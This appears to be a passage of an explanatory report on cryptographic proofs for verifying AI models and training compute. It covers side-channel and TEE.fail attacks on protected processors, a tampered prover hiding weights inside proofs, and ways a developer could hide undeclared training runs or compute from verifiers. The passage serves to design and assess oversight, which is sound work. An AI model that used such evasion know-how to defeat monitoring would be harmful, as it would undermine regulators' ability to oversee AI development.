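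Using two proof systems based on different mathematics would also protect against a break in one of them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends such combinations for encryption. For an AI model, the developer would have to pay for both proofs and show that both commitments are to the same weights.

Publishing the circuits lets outsiders look for missing checks. Gold and colleagues publish code and correctness arguments for the parts that JSTprove uses most, such as matrix multiplication and rounding. A complete circuit reveals the model's architecture, so a developer that wants to keep the architecture secret could publish the reusable parts and show the full circuit only to an auditor.

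Operators also need a way to quickly stop accepting proofs. The security firm Cantina points out that operators often can't detect forgeries directly, and describes how the Solana blockchain switched off the affected function after researchers found a flaw in its proof program. A regulator that suspended proofs would need another way to check models, such as inspections or hardware attestation, until the repair was ready.

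## Can the secrets leak although the proof reveals nothing?

Zero knowledge limits what a verifier can learn from the messages that make up a proof. It doesn't cover the public statement that the proof supports or the computer that produces it. Part of a developer's secret model can therefore leak even if every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge.

The guarantee about messages also depends on fresh random numbers. Suppose a prover must show it knows the toy model's secret weight, 3. In a simplified version of a common step, the verifier picks a challenge c, and the prover picks a random mask m and replies with m + 3c modulo 101. If m is 40 and c is 10, the reply is 70, which reveals nothing because m could have been any number. If the prover uses the same mask again for the challenge 4, it replies 52. Subtracting the replies removes the mask and leaves 18, which is the weight times 6, the difference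 between the two challenges. Song therefore warns that operators must erase masks after use and never restore them from a saved copy of the machine.

Hash-based commitments can also leak the weights if they are used for too many proofs. The developer encodes the weights as the values of polynomials at many points, and many designs reveal a few of these values in each proof. Enough values determine the polynomial, just as two points determine the line 3x + 5. Adding random coefficients raises the number of values an outsider needs, but someone who collects enough proofs will still get that many. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, according to Solberg, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 to a batch. Song's system avoids the limit by checking these values inside the proof, where outsiders never see them.

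### What the statement gives away

Two correct answers are enough to work out both weights of the toy model, however well the proofs hide them. Recovering the weights of a large model takes far more answers, but the same principle applies. Researchers have reconstructed small neural networks from their answers alone and recovered the final layer of some commercial language models from the token probabilities the models returned.

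A test score reveals much less than a list of answers. A test of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so one score carries at most about 10 bits of information. One-token answers to the same questions, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, can carry up to about 16,600 bits if the developer publishes them. But several scores together can reveal whether the model answered a particular question correctly, even when no single score does. If a model gets 910 of 1,000 questions right, and 909 of the 999 that remain after the auditor removes one, it must have answered the removed question correctly.

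The size of the circuit can also leak information. *Cheesecloth* (2023), which describes a system for proving that a program has a vulnerability, points out that a proof statement can reveal information about the secret input. In some systems, the circuit reveals an upper limit on how long the program ran. For a neural network, it can similarly reveal the number and width of the layers. Song's design hides these within a public size limit but leaves hiding which family of architectures the model belongs to for future work. The statement also includes the usage figures that commercial services already return, so a verifier learns how many hidden reasoning tokens the model produced, but not what they were.

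Provers can often save work by fitting such limits to the secret, because this makes the circuit smaller. In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), which covers proofs that a logical formula has no solution, a setting k limits how many reasoning steps the prover can join together. The value of k that needs the least memory depends on the hidden reasoning, so the paper recommends choosing k without looking at that reasoning. It also warns against proving the same thing with several values of k, since the results together could reveal how long the chains of steps are.

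### Timing and memory

The time a prover takes to make a proof can reveal information about its secret. In *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson (2020) found that proving time in the software for the cryptocurrency Zcash depended on the amount of money being sent, which the proof was supposed to hide. This can happen when a program skips zeros to save time, so it finishes sooner if the secret contains more of them. If a prover for a neural network did this, its running time would reveal roughly how many neurons were inactive.

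The researchers call the correlation strong in their summary on Stanford University's website, but say that attackers might find it hard to measure from a distance. Their successful remote attacks targeted the recipient's software instead. They could tell whether the owner of a computer on the network was the recipient of an anonymous payment in Zcash or Monero, another private currency, by timing how the computer responded. Both projects fixed those flaws.

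An attacker who can run a program on the prover's own processor has better options. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024), in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, studied attacks on the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. One of them works as follows:

1. The attacker removes a piece of shared program code from the cache.
2. The prover processes some secret data.
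3. The attacker loads the same code again and measures how long this takes. If it loads quickly, the prover has just used it.

This matters when the prover runs different code for different secrets. Suppose a program adds 2 to a secret number modulo 101 and subtracts 101 only when the sum is 101 or more. An attacker who detects the subtraction knows that the secret was 99 or 100.

Mukherjee and colleagues found this kind of leak in versions of Poseidon, a hash function that many proof systems use. With 31-bit numbers, the attacker typically learned one bit of each number, and at most nine. Another hash function, Reinforced Concrete, uses lookup tables, and the positions the prover reads depend on the secret. Two versions of Reinforced Concrete revealed about 46% of their input on average, and one of them could reveal all of it. Zero-knowledge masks don't prevent these leaks, because the attacker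 observes the masks too.

These experiments attacked hash functions, not complete provers, and the researchers sometimes added instructions that made the leak easier to see. Hash-based proofs are also harder to exploit because the prover mixes the secret values thoroughly before hashing them, which makes it hard to trace a few leaked bits back to those values. The results still matter for AI because the researchers' list of potentially leaky software includes the code base of Kimchi, the proof system behind ZK-DeepSeek. They didn't attack Kimchi itself, and its developers may have changed the code since.

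Programmers can prevent these leaks by writing code that takes the same steps whatever the secret is. Mukherjee and colleagues report that this makes the code only slightly slower. Writing such code is much harder for a model designed to skip most of its weights.

### Which experts ran

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choice of experts depends on both the secret weights and the customer's text. With 128 experts, each choice carries up to 7 bits of information per token and layer. A competitor who saw many of these choices could use them to train a copy of the router. If some experts handle mostly medical text or mostly computer code, the choices might also reveal what another customer is asking about.

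FlashProve and Song's system both keep the routing out of the proof, but they save work by proving only the experts that ran. Song's prover never reads the weights of the others. Someone who can watch the machine's memory traffic or power use might therefore work out which experts it is proving.

The obvious remedy, doing the same work for every expert, takes too much computation. A window of 1,024 tokens gives each of 128 experts an average of 8 tokens per layer, but the router could send all 1,024 to a single expert. Preparing every expert for that case would multiply the experts' share of the work by 128. A smaller limit, such as 32 tokens per expert, would multiply it by only 4, but a request that exceeded the limit would fail or need special treatment, which an outsider might notice.

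Song prevents customers from seeing differences in size and timing. Every proof of a given type has the same size and contains the same number of checks, and the service releases each proof at a fixed time, even if it is ready earlier. The service also gives proofs random identifiers, because consecutive numbers would show each customer how many requests the others were sending. Song's security theorem covers the messages and their release times, but not what someone inside the data centre could learn by watching the machines.

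### When a proof doesn't arrive

A failed proof can also leak information. Suppose a prover for the toy model can't handle sums of 101 or more, and the customer sees only whether each proof succeeded. The customer tries the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the proof first fails at 32, because 3 × 32 + 5 = 101. This narrows the 10,201 possible pairs of weights to six.

Song shows that even rare failures break strict zero knowledge if they depend on hidden values. If an honest proof fails about once in a million requests, an attacker who sends a million requests has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Announcing an outage whenever this happens doesn't help, because the announcement reveals the same information.

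Such failures could be common in a badly configured system. Song checked 3,024 results from two kinds of matrix multiplication, run with a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and 2,268 fell outside the proof's tolerance for rounding error. To prevent this, Song sets the tolerance so that no honest computation can exceed it, which works only if the chips and software round numbers as the developer has promised.

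### Renting a prover

A proof hides the witness from the verifier, but the machine that makes the proof needs access to it. A developer that pays another company to make its proofs would normally have to give that company the model's weights and, for a proof of training, the training data as well. Developers have some incentive to outsource proving because it takes so much more GPU time than running the model.

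Proving in-house also creates more places where secrets can leak. FlashProve makes proofs on different hardware from the machines that serve replies, so the developer has to protect the weights in both places. Song's design saves a record of each computation on several machines, so that a crash can't prevent a proof. That record includes the model's hidden reasoning and internal values.

In principle, a developer could split the weights between several companies that compute on them jointly, or encrypt them in a way that still allows computation. Pal and colleagues write that both methods add significant overhead even to ordinary inference, and proving would add more. A rented machine with a protected processor is more practical.

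### Leaks that allow forgery

Proofs about a model remain sound even if its weights leak. Soundness has to hold against a dishonest prover who knows all the weights, masks and random strings, so learning them doesn't help a thief prove something false. However, a thief with the weights and the commitment's random string could run a rival service whose proofs all match the developer's commitment. Customers of that service would still get the committed model's replies.

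Other secrets must stay hidden from the developer, because a dishonest one could use them to support a false or misleading claim. They include the τ of a trusted setup, a hospital's signing key and an auditor's unused test examples.

This difference should determine who keeps each secret. A developer has good reason to protect its own weights but not a key that stops it from cheating, so it must not be able to obtain that key. Hardware attestation is difficult to trust because the key is inside a machine that the operator owns.

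### Breaking a protected processor

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called *TEE.fail*. They built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records everything that passes between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the parts cost less than $1,000 and that two other attacks on protected processors had appeared weeks earlier.

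Protected processors from Intel and AMD encrypt the data they send to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can therefore recognise when a value recurs and gradually work out secrets from the pattern. Researchers extracted attestation keys this way, including from fully updated machines that counted as trustworthy. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report that a machine is running approved software when it isn't. The researchers showed that the stolen keys also defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, so an operator could run an AI model unprotected and still pass the check.

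The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals lack but the owner of the data centre has. Attestation is meant to keep that owner honest. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix.

Model weights have leaked from protected processors too. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by studying encrypted data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher put fake secrets into prompts and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, then disconnected three providers, one of which apparently runs models only on protected processors. The sample is small, and the secrets may have escaped through ordinary software without anyone breaking the hardware.

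Generating the cryptographic proof inside a protected processor limits the damage from an attack like *TEE.fail*. The attacker might get the weights but still couldn't forge a proof. If the verifier relied on attestation alone, one stolen key could expose the weights and also make the verifier's evidence worthless.

### Proofs on a regulator's demand

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. A regulator enforcing such limits would want proofs about a company's most valuable weights. The company is safest if it writes or inspects the proving program itself and runs it on its own machines. The regulator loses nothing by agreeing to this, because the proof's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote the program.

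A program supplied by someone else would be dangerous, because a proof contains many random-looking numbers that the prover chooses. A tampered program could replace some of them with encrypted pieces of the weights, and the proof would still be valid. If it could hide weights in 1% of each 18.78 MB FlashProve proof, about 1.2 million proofs would leak all 232 GB of Maverick's weights.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check data centres whose operators and inspectors don't trust each other. To guard against leaks, the machines have no connection to outside networks, people monitor them physically, and operators wipe their memory. The same measures would suit a proving machine, but its proofs have to leave the building, so the developer would also need to check the program that generates them.

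The developer and the regulator would also have to agree on how many questions the regulator may ask. If the regulator could choose unlimited fresh examples, it, or anyone who hacked it, could extract much of the model's behaviour. Proving only that a score is above the agreed threshold would reveal one bit per test instead of about ten. The circuit's size limits should be fixed before anyone looks at how the secret model behaves.

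Failed proofs are a harder problem. A missing proof has to count as a failed check, so the developer needs a prover that almost never fails on honest work. Song's target is at most about one failure per million replies, including failures caused by delays and broken machines.

A developer can't take back weights that someone has copied, whereas a regulator that discovers a false proof can demand a new one. Before using such a system on its best model, a developer could test it on a decoy whose weights have no commercial value. It could pay outside experts to try to extract those weights, giving some only the proofs and others access to the building.

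## Can proofs bound total training compute or rule out undeclared runs?

No proof about a model can show that its developer trained nothing else. A proof of training shows that a run with certain properties exists. Ruling out other runs would require evidence about every machine the developer could have used, and no committed data covers all of them.

Suppose an honest developer trains one model and proves the run. A dishonest developer trains the same model in the same way, but also trains a larger one in another building and doesn't declare that run. When the verifier asks for a proof, the dishonest developer runs the honest developer's proving program on the smaller model. The verifier gets the same kind of messages from both developers, so it has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. Better cryptography can't change this, because the argument doesn't depend on how the proof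 works. Asking more questions doesn't help either if all the answers come from the developer, who can answer as if the larger model didn't exist.

Proofs can establish negative claims about a committed list. A developer can prove that a certain book isn't in its committed training data, because a circuit can check every item. It could likewise commit to a list of its training runs and prove that none exceeded a compute limit. But this wouldn't prove that the list is complete, so it couldn't rule out undeclared runs.

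### What a proof of a whole run counts

A proof of a whole run does establish how many operations the stated procedure takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for large dense language models, in which every token uses every weight:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. Training 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about

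6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The model in the example is 10% below the threshold. Providers currently estimate this count themselves, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A proof could replace the estimate with an exact count of the operations in the proved run.

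In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to enforce such a limit during training:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the data and a private description of one training step. It also publishes a maximum number of operations.
2. During training, the developer publishes commitments to the weights and intermediate results of every step. A device that the auditor controls records the traffic between the machines.
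3. Once these commitments are final, the auditor picks steps at random, and the developer proves them. Each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and checks that the total is within the maximum.

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype to take about three years, and they note that nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use.

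Checking randomly chosen training steps would be adequate for counting operations. If 1% of the steps are wrong, 1,000 checks miss all the wrong ones in only about one of every 23,000 audits. If a run has 100,000 steps and only one is wrong, that step would go undetected 99% of the time with the same number of checks, but an ordinary step adds only a hundred-thousandth of the total operations.

The recording device is meant to catch a developer that does more work on the declared machines than it reports. Extra training steps would produce extra traffic. Extra data would show up in the random checks, because some steps would use examples outside the committed data set. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that two checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that trains on ten times the declared data, and that 49 checks give the same chance of catching one that trains on 10% more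 than it declared. But the device records traffic only from the declared machines, so it can't detect a run in another building.

Even for the declared model, the running total counts only enough computation to turn the committed starting weights, settings and data into the final weights. The developer may have used much more to produce those inputs.

### Starting weights

The toy model's training step took the weights from 1 and 3 to 3 and 5. Suppose the developer had already reached 3 and 5 in a long secret run. The developer could then commit to 3 and 5 as the starting weights and prove one step on the example "input 1, correct answer 8". The model already outputs 8, so the error is zero and the step changes nothing. The proof is valid, but it covers only that one step.

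A developer could do the same with a large model by proving only the last stage of training. If it trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and then proves a final stage of 100 billion tokens, the proof covers 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the real total. The developer might have an innocent reason for this, since a short stage takes much less work to prove.

The verifier has to know where the starting weights came from. Training from scratch begins with random weights, which a developer can generate from a short public seed using a fixed formula. The proof would include a check that the starting weights match the seed. A 256-bit seed is far too short to contain a trained model. A public source of random numbers could supply the seed after the developer has committed to its data and settings, so the developer can't try thousands of seeds in advance and keep the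 best one.

The main protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proves that training began from the committed weights, but not that those weights were random. They leave that check to a later upgrade, which still needs agreed rules for turning random numbers into rounded weights. Until then, the running total is an upper limit only on training done after the commitment.

A run can also start from an earlier model if that model has its own proof. The verifier checks that the first run's final weights and the second run's starting weights have the same commitment, then adds the two counts. The European Commission likewise counts the training behind any existing weights that a developer builds on or merges. Averaging the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations gives a model with a total of at least 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. If one of them is a public model without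 a training proof, the verifier has to rely on the maker's estimate for that model.

### Failed runs and searches for good settings

The toy model reached the right answer in one step because the learning rate was ½. A rate of ¼ would have produced weights of 2 and 4 and an answer of 6, and a rate of 1 would have produced weights of 5 and 7 and an answer of 12. The developer may have tried both before finding ½, but a proof of the successful run covers only that run's single step.

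Searches of this kind can use far more computation than the final run. A developer that trains 20 full-size versions of the example model and keeps the best has used 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, but its proof for the chosen version covers only the 9 × 10²⁴ used to train that version.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. The European Commission doesn't count evaluations, or computation that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into better training methods. A developer's small trial runs therefore usually don't count towards the EU threshold, and a proof that omits them gives the right total for that purpose. The 19 discarded full-size versions are a harder case, because the guidelines don't mention them. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies when an AI system runs the experiments and uses the results, because humans are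 then no longer the ones learning the lessons.

An agreement to slow AI development would probably need to count compute from trial runs as well as final runs. A company learns from trial runs how to train better models, so a limit on each final run would leave much of its progress unrestricted.

### Data from an undeclared model

Distillation transfers what one model has learned to another through training data. Suppose a developer spends months training the toy model, the teacher, to compute 3x + 5, then records two of its outputs, 5 on input 0 and 8 on input 1. The developer can then train a second model, the student, from these outputs alone, since one weight is 5 and the other is 8 − 5 = 3. The student's whole training is one subtraction, so a proof of that training would count the subtraction but not the months spent training the teacher.

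Real students need far more data, but the saving can still be large enough to affect the legal threshold. Suppose a teacher with a trillion weights wrote one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example. Writing text needs only forward passes, at about two operations per weight per token:

2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

This raises the total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The proof of the student's training still gives 9 × 10²⁴, because the circuit receives the tokens as numbers, without any record of who wrote them.

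The AI Act's recitals expressly include synthetic data generation in the training compute total. According to the European Commission, a provider must also count the compute used to generate any of the teacher model's text that the developer discarded. If the developer kept only one token in ten, generating the teacher's text took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which alone is twice the threshold. Publicly accessible synthetic text is exempt, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

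The guidelines also exclude the training of the teacher. Training a teacher with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as the student's run. The official total can therefore omit most of the computation behind a model even when the developer reports correctly.

| Computation | Operations in the examples | Does a proof of the final run count it? | Does the EU total include it? |
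|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 9 × 10²⁴ | yes | yes |
| Earlier training of the starting weights | any number | no | yes |
| Small trial runs | any number | no | no, if only people learn from them |
| Teacher's writing, all used | 2 × 10²⁴ | no | yes, unless the text is public |
| Teacher's writing, one token in ten used | 2 × 10²⁵ | no | yes, unless the text is public |
| Training of the teacher | 9 × 10²⁵ | no | no |

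A developer that declares the teacher model it used to generate synthetic text can also prove the compute this took. It would commit to the teacher's weights, prove inference for a random sample of the text, and add the compute for generating the text to its total. It would also need to report how much text it discarded, since the final data set doesn't show this.

An undeclared teacher is much harder to detect. Some forms of distillation use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so an auditor who saw the data format would know that a teacher existed. A developer can avoid revealing this by training on the teacher's output as ordinary text instead. If outside publishers signed the training text, the developer couldn't add its own unnoticed, but a publisher may have used an AI model to write what it signed.

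### A delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a negative claim of this kind when he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay would run from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the delay doesn't apply to all of Anthropic's research and development. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security incident had forced his company to pause training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

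Competitors have good reason to want evidence for such claims. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pretended to wait could gain a valuable lead over one that actually waited.

A future proof could support part of Anthropic's claim. Suppose the company generated its starting weights from a random number that a public source published in January, and later proved the whole run. Nobody could have known the number in December, so the proved run must have started in January or later. But the proof would not show whether Anthropic had also trained a similar model in December and used it to choose settings or write training data for the January run.

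The claim would also need more exact wording. A company could keep its promise about the "next model" while training a large model and calling it an experiment. A verifier could much more easily test a statement such as "no run above 10²⁴ operations took place on these machines between these dates".

People with access to the company can provide better evidence than a proof. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could check the job schedule on the company's chips, read internal plans and question engineers. Their evidence would be strongest if they could choose what to inspect without asking the company first.

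Employees are another source of evidence, since a secret pretraining run would probably involve many people, any of whom might report it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. They also describe a way to rule out a large undeclared run at known data centres by showing that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for. This method depends on knowing where the chips are.

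Special hardware could narrow the negative claim to a fixed list of machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. Because these processors would have a record of everything their chips do, they could combine their records and sign a statement that no model above a certain limit was ever trained on a particular set of devices. This would be a form of hardware attestation, with the same risk of stolen keys, and it wouldn't cover chips without the extra processor.

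### Could developers prove everything they run?

A law could require developers to provide a proof for every training run, but nobody outside the company would notice if a developer broke it by training in secret. A customer who receives a reply without a proof can tell that the proof is missing, but outsiders don't have the results of a secret run, so they wouldn't know to ask for a proof.

Proving everything would also take far too much computation with existing methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. The example run would take about 13 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs working at half their peak speed, and proving it on the same GPUs would take about 17,600 years.

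Their own design would cost much less, though these figures are also estimates. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, they calculate that proving one full training step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost about $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training itself. Random checks would reduce this to about $326,000. The developer would also pay 2–10% more for training, mainly because the GPUs would have to add numbers in a fixed order to make the results exactly reproducible.

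If the design works, cost will no longer be a strong objection for a large run of this kind. But the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or runs spread over several data centres. Developers would also need a tool that reliably translates their training code into the required description, and nobody has built one. Translation would be especially burdensome for small experiments because research teams change their code constantly.

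A requirement to prove declared runs could still be useful if the law also banned companies from selling any model without a chain of proofs back to random starting weights. A company then couldn't openly sell a model from a secret run, and an employee who knew about the run could report a clear violation. But the company could still use the secret model internally, for example to do research or to generate training data for a model whose run it can prove.

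## What would it take to account for all the compute?

Compute accounting means comparing what a set of chips could have computed with what their operator has declared. A proof can't show that a developer's list of runs is complete, but if verified workloads account for nearly all of the chips' capacity, too little is left for a large undeclared run.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that speed over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

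10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

If verified workloads account for 8.5 × 10²⁴ of these operations, about 1.9 × 10²⁴ remain unaccounted for. That rules out a secret run of 10²⁵ operations on these chips during the month. But a run can last longer than a month, and six months with the same gap would leave 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations unaccounted for, enough for such a run. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps across months.

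### Estimating what the chips did

The result depends heavily on the assumed 40% utilisation. If the chips averaged 50%, they performed 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the unexplained part more than doubles to 4.5 × 10²⁴. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the software. There is no simple way to measure it from outside.

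Chips also repeat operations to save memory. During training, they often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the total number of operations, and with more repetition, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier who measured the larger number would have to determine whether the extra 5 × 10²⁴ came from repetition or a secret run. A proof of training wouldn't settle this, because it covers the operations in the stated procedure, not the ones the chips performed.

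Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the comparison:

- The verifier counts chip-hours and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. The example covers 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% of full speed, the declared work needed 5.9 million of them, which leaves 1.3 million. At 50%, it needed only 4.7 million, which leaves 2.5 million.
- The verifier estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use and limits how much repetition the operator may claim. A complete ban on repetition would make training much less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the method suits it better.
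- The verifier checks that each chip's power use rises and falls as the declared work would make it. An operator might get around this by squeezing the work into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern.

A cautious verifier will assume high efficiency, so that a company can't hide computation by running its chips more efficiently than expected. This can make an honest company look guilty. If it declared all its computation but reached only 40% efficiency when the verifier assumed 50%, a fifth of its chip-hours would be unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency that companies achieve in practice and helping less efficient operators reach it.

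### Checking the declarations

Baker and colleagues divide the whole problem into four questions:

- Did the declared workloads run as stated?
- Did they follow the rules?
- Did the known chips do anything else?
- Are there chips that the verifier doesn't know about?

A cheater will target the question the verifier is worst at answering. If the verifier would catch a false declaration 99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a sensible cheater will build the data centre and have a 70% chance of going undetected.

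Cryptographic proofs are most useful for checking declared workloads. Suppose the company says it served ten trillion tokens to customers, but served five trillion and used the remaining time for secret training. The verifier can make the company commit to a list of all its requests and replies, then demand proofs of inference for a random sample. As with spot checks of replies, a small sample would expose a lie this large, provided a proof system can handle the model and the requests. The company would have to keep its customers' text until the check, which may conflict with promises to delete it.

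Even so, valid proofs don't show that the registered chips did all the work the company declared. The company could compute a reply once and list it a million times, so the verifier has to look for duplicates. It could also declare a wasteful program and run a faster one that gives the same result. For the toy model f(x) = 3x + 5, it could claim to find 3x by adding up x copies of 3 but multiply instead.

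Baker and colleagues rely mainly on re-running random parts of the declared work, which could be done in a small, jointly guarded data centre. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, while the company controls what leaves the building, so little more than a verdict gets out. The same method can cover other work companies do on AI chips, such as physics simulations.

They gave cryptographic proofs a minor role because they estimated in early 2025 that proving a computation took 500,000 times as much computation as the work itself. The estimate was for inference, although others have since quoted it for training. They assumed that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which took 803 seconds, covered a single token, while ordinary inference on the same kind of chip produced 668 tokens a second. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times, so the estimate is obsolete for inference. Nobody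 has shown a comparable improvement for training.

### Watching the known chips

An early plan for checking what chips really did came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It works as follows:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
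3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer matches each snapshot to a transcript. Both sides then repeat parts of the training to check that it leads to the snapshot.

A secret training run leaves snapshots that match no permitted transcript. If it used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips and left a snapshot on each, inspecting 29 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding one. The plan uses hashes to keep the weights and transcripts confidential, and signatures to show that a chip has the right software. Shavit rejected cryptographic proofs of the training itself as far too inefficient, a fair judgement in 2023.

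Scher and Thiergart propose a way to avoid checking some of the work. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Training across many groups requires them to exchange corrections to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one set of corrections at two bytes each takes up 200 GB, while a reply of 1,000 tokens takes up a few kilobytes and can easily be sent over a slow connection. Chips limited in this way could therefore serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. The method uses no cryptography, but inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had added a faster cable.

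The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose would remove much of the guesswork about utilisation, because a second processor inside each chip's case would monitor the chip directly. This processor's signed statements needn't reveal the exact number of operations. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping the chip if the owner doesn't install an approved software update every three months. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its signing key.

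This design relies on signatures and encryption, so a verifier has to trust the hardware that holds the keys, and researchers have already stolen such keys from existing protected processors. A mistake in the hardware could also mean replacing the chips. By the figures Baker and colleagues use, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore see an advantage in separate monitoring devices, which inspectors can add to existing chips and replace more easily.

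Cryptography has its largest role in the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which uses proofs of randomly chosen training steps. The auditor's recording device links these proofs to work on particular machines. It publishes hashes of the traffic because storing all of it would be impractical. Baker and colleagues estimate that data from a single network tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds.

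The device records traffic between servers but not between the chips inside one server. Llama 4 Maverick runs on eight H100s, which fit in a single server, so a company could use an undeclared model of that size to write training data with very little traffic for the device to record. The verifier would instead have to notice that the declared run was slower than it should have been.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest. They want to start with a proof for a language-model network with only a million weights, and if that were impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Another problem is that making results exactly reproducible currently adds 23% to 82% to the running time of one important part of the backward pass. They want to reduce that to under 5%.

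Accidental hardware faults are a further difficulty. Chips make an undetected error about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use, so a run of ten million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. A failed check could therefore be an accident, and a cheater could try to disguise deliberate changes as faults.

### How ready are the parts?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. These include operation counters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training. The former US reporting rules, like the EU's, relied on companies' own figures instead.

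| Element | Role of cryptography | Readiness, as the authors rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by inspection | none | possible at once, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | none | probably needs only minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Power metering | none | ready for coarse detection, but identifying AI work needs more engineering (Ansari) |
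| Estimating operations from sensors | none in the measurement | unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Analysing network traffic | hashes of the traffic in some designs | unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Operation counters in chips | signed licences in some designs | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread (Ansari) |
| Sealed chips with a second processor | signatures and encryption | some version is feasible, but early ones may be less secure (Petrie and colleagues) |
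| Proofs of a frontier training run | commitments and proofs | about three years to a deployable prototype (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) |
| Whistleblower programmes | none | ready to use, with unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |

Even the methods rated as ready have had little testing against cheating. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work. No published study reports how often detecting training from power use alone raises false alarms.

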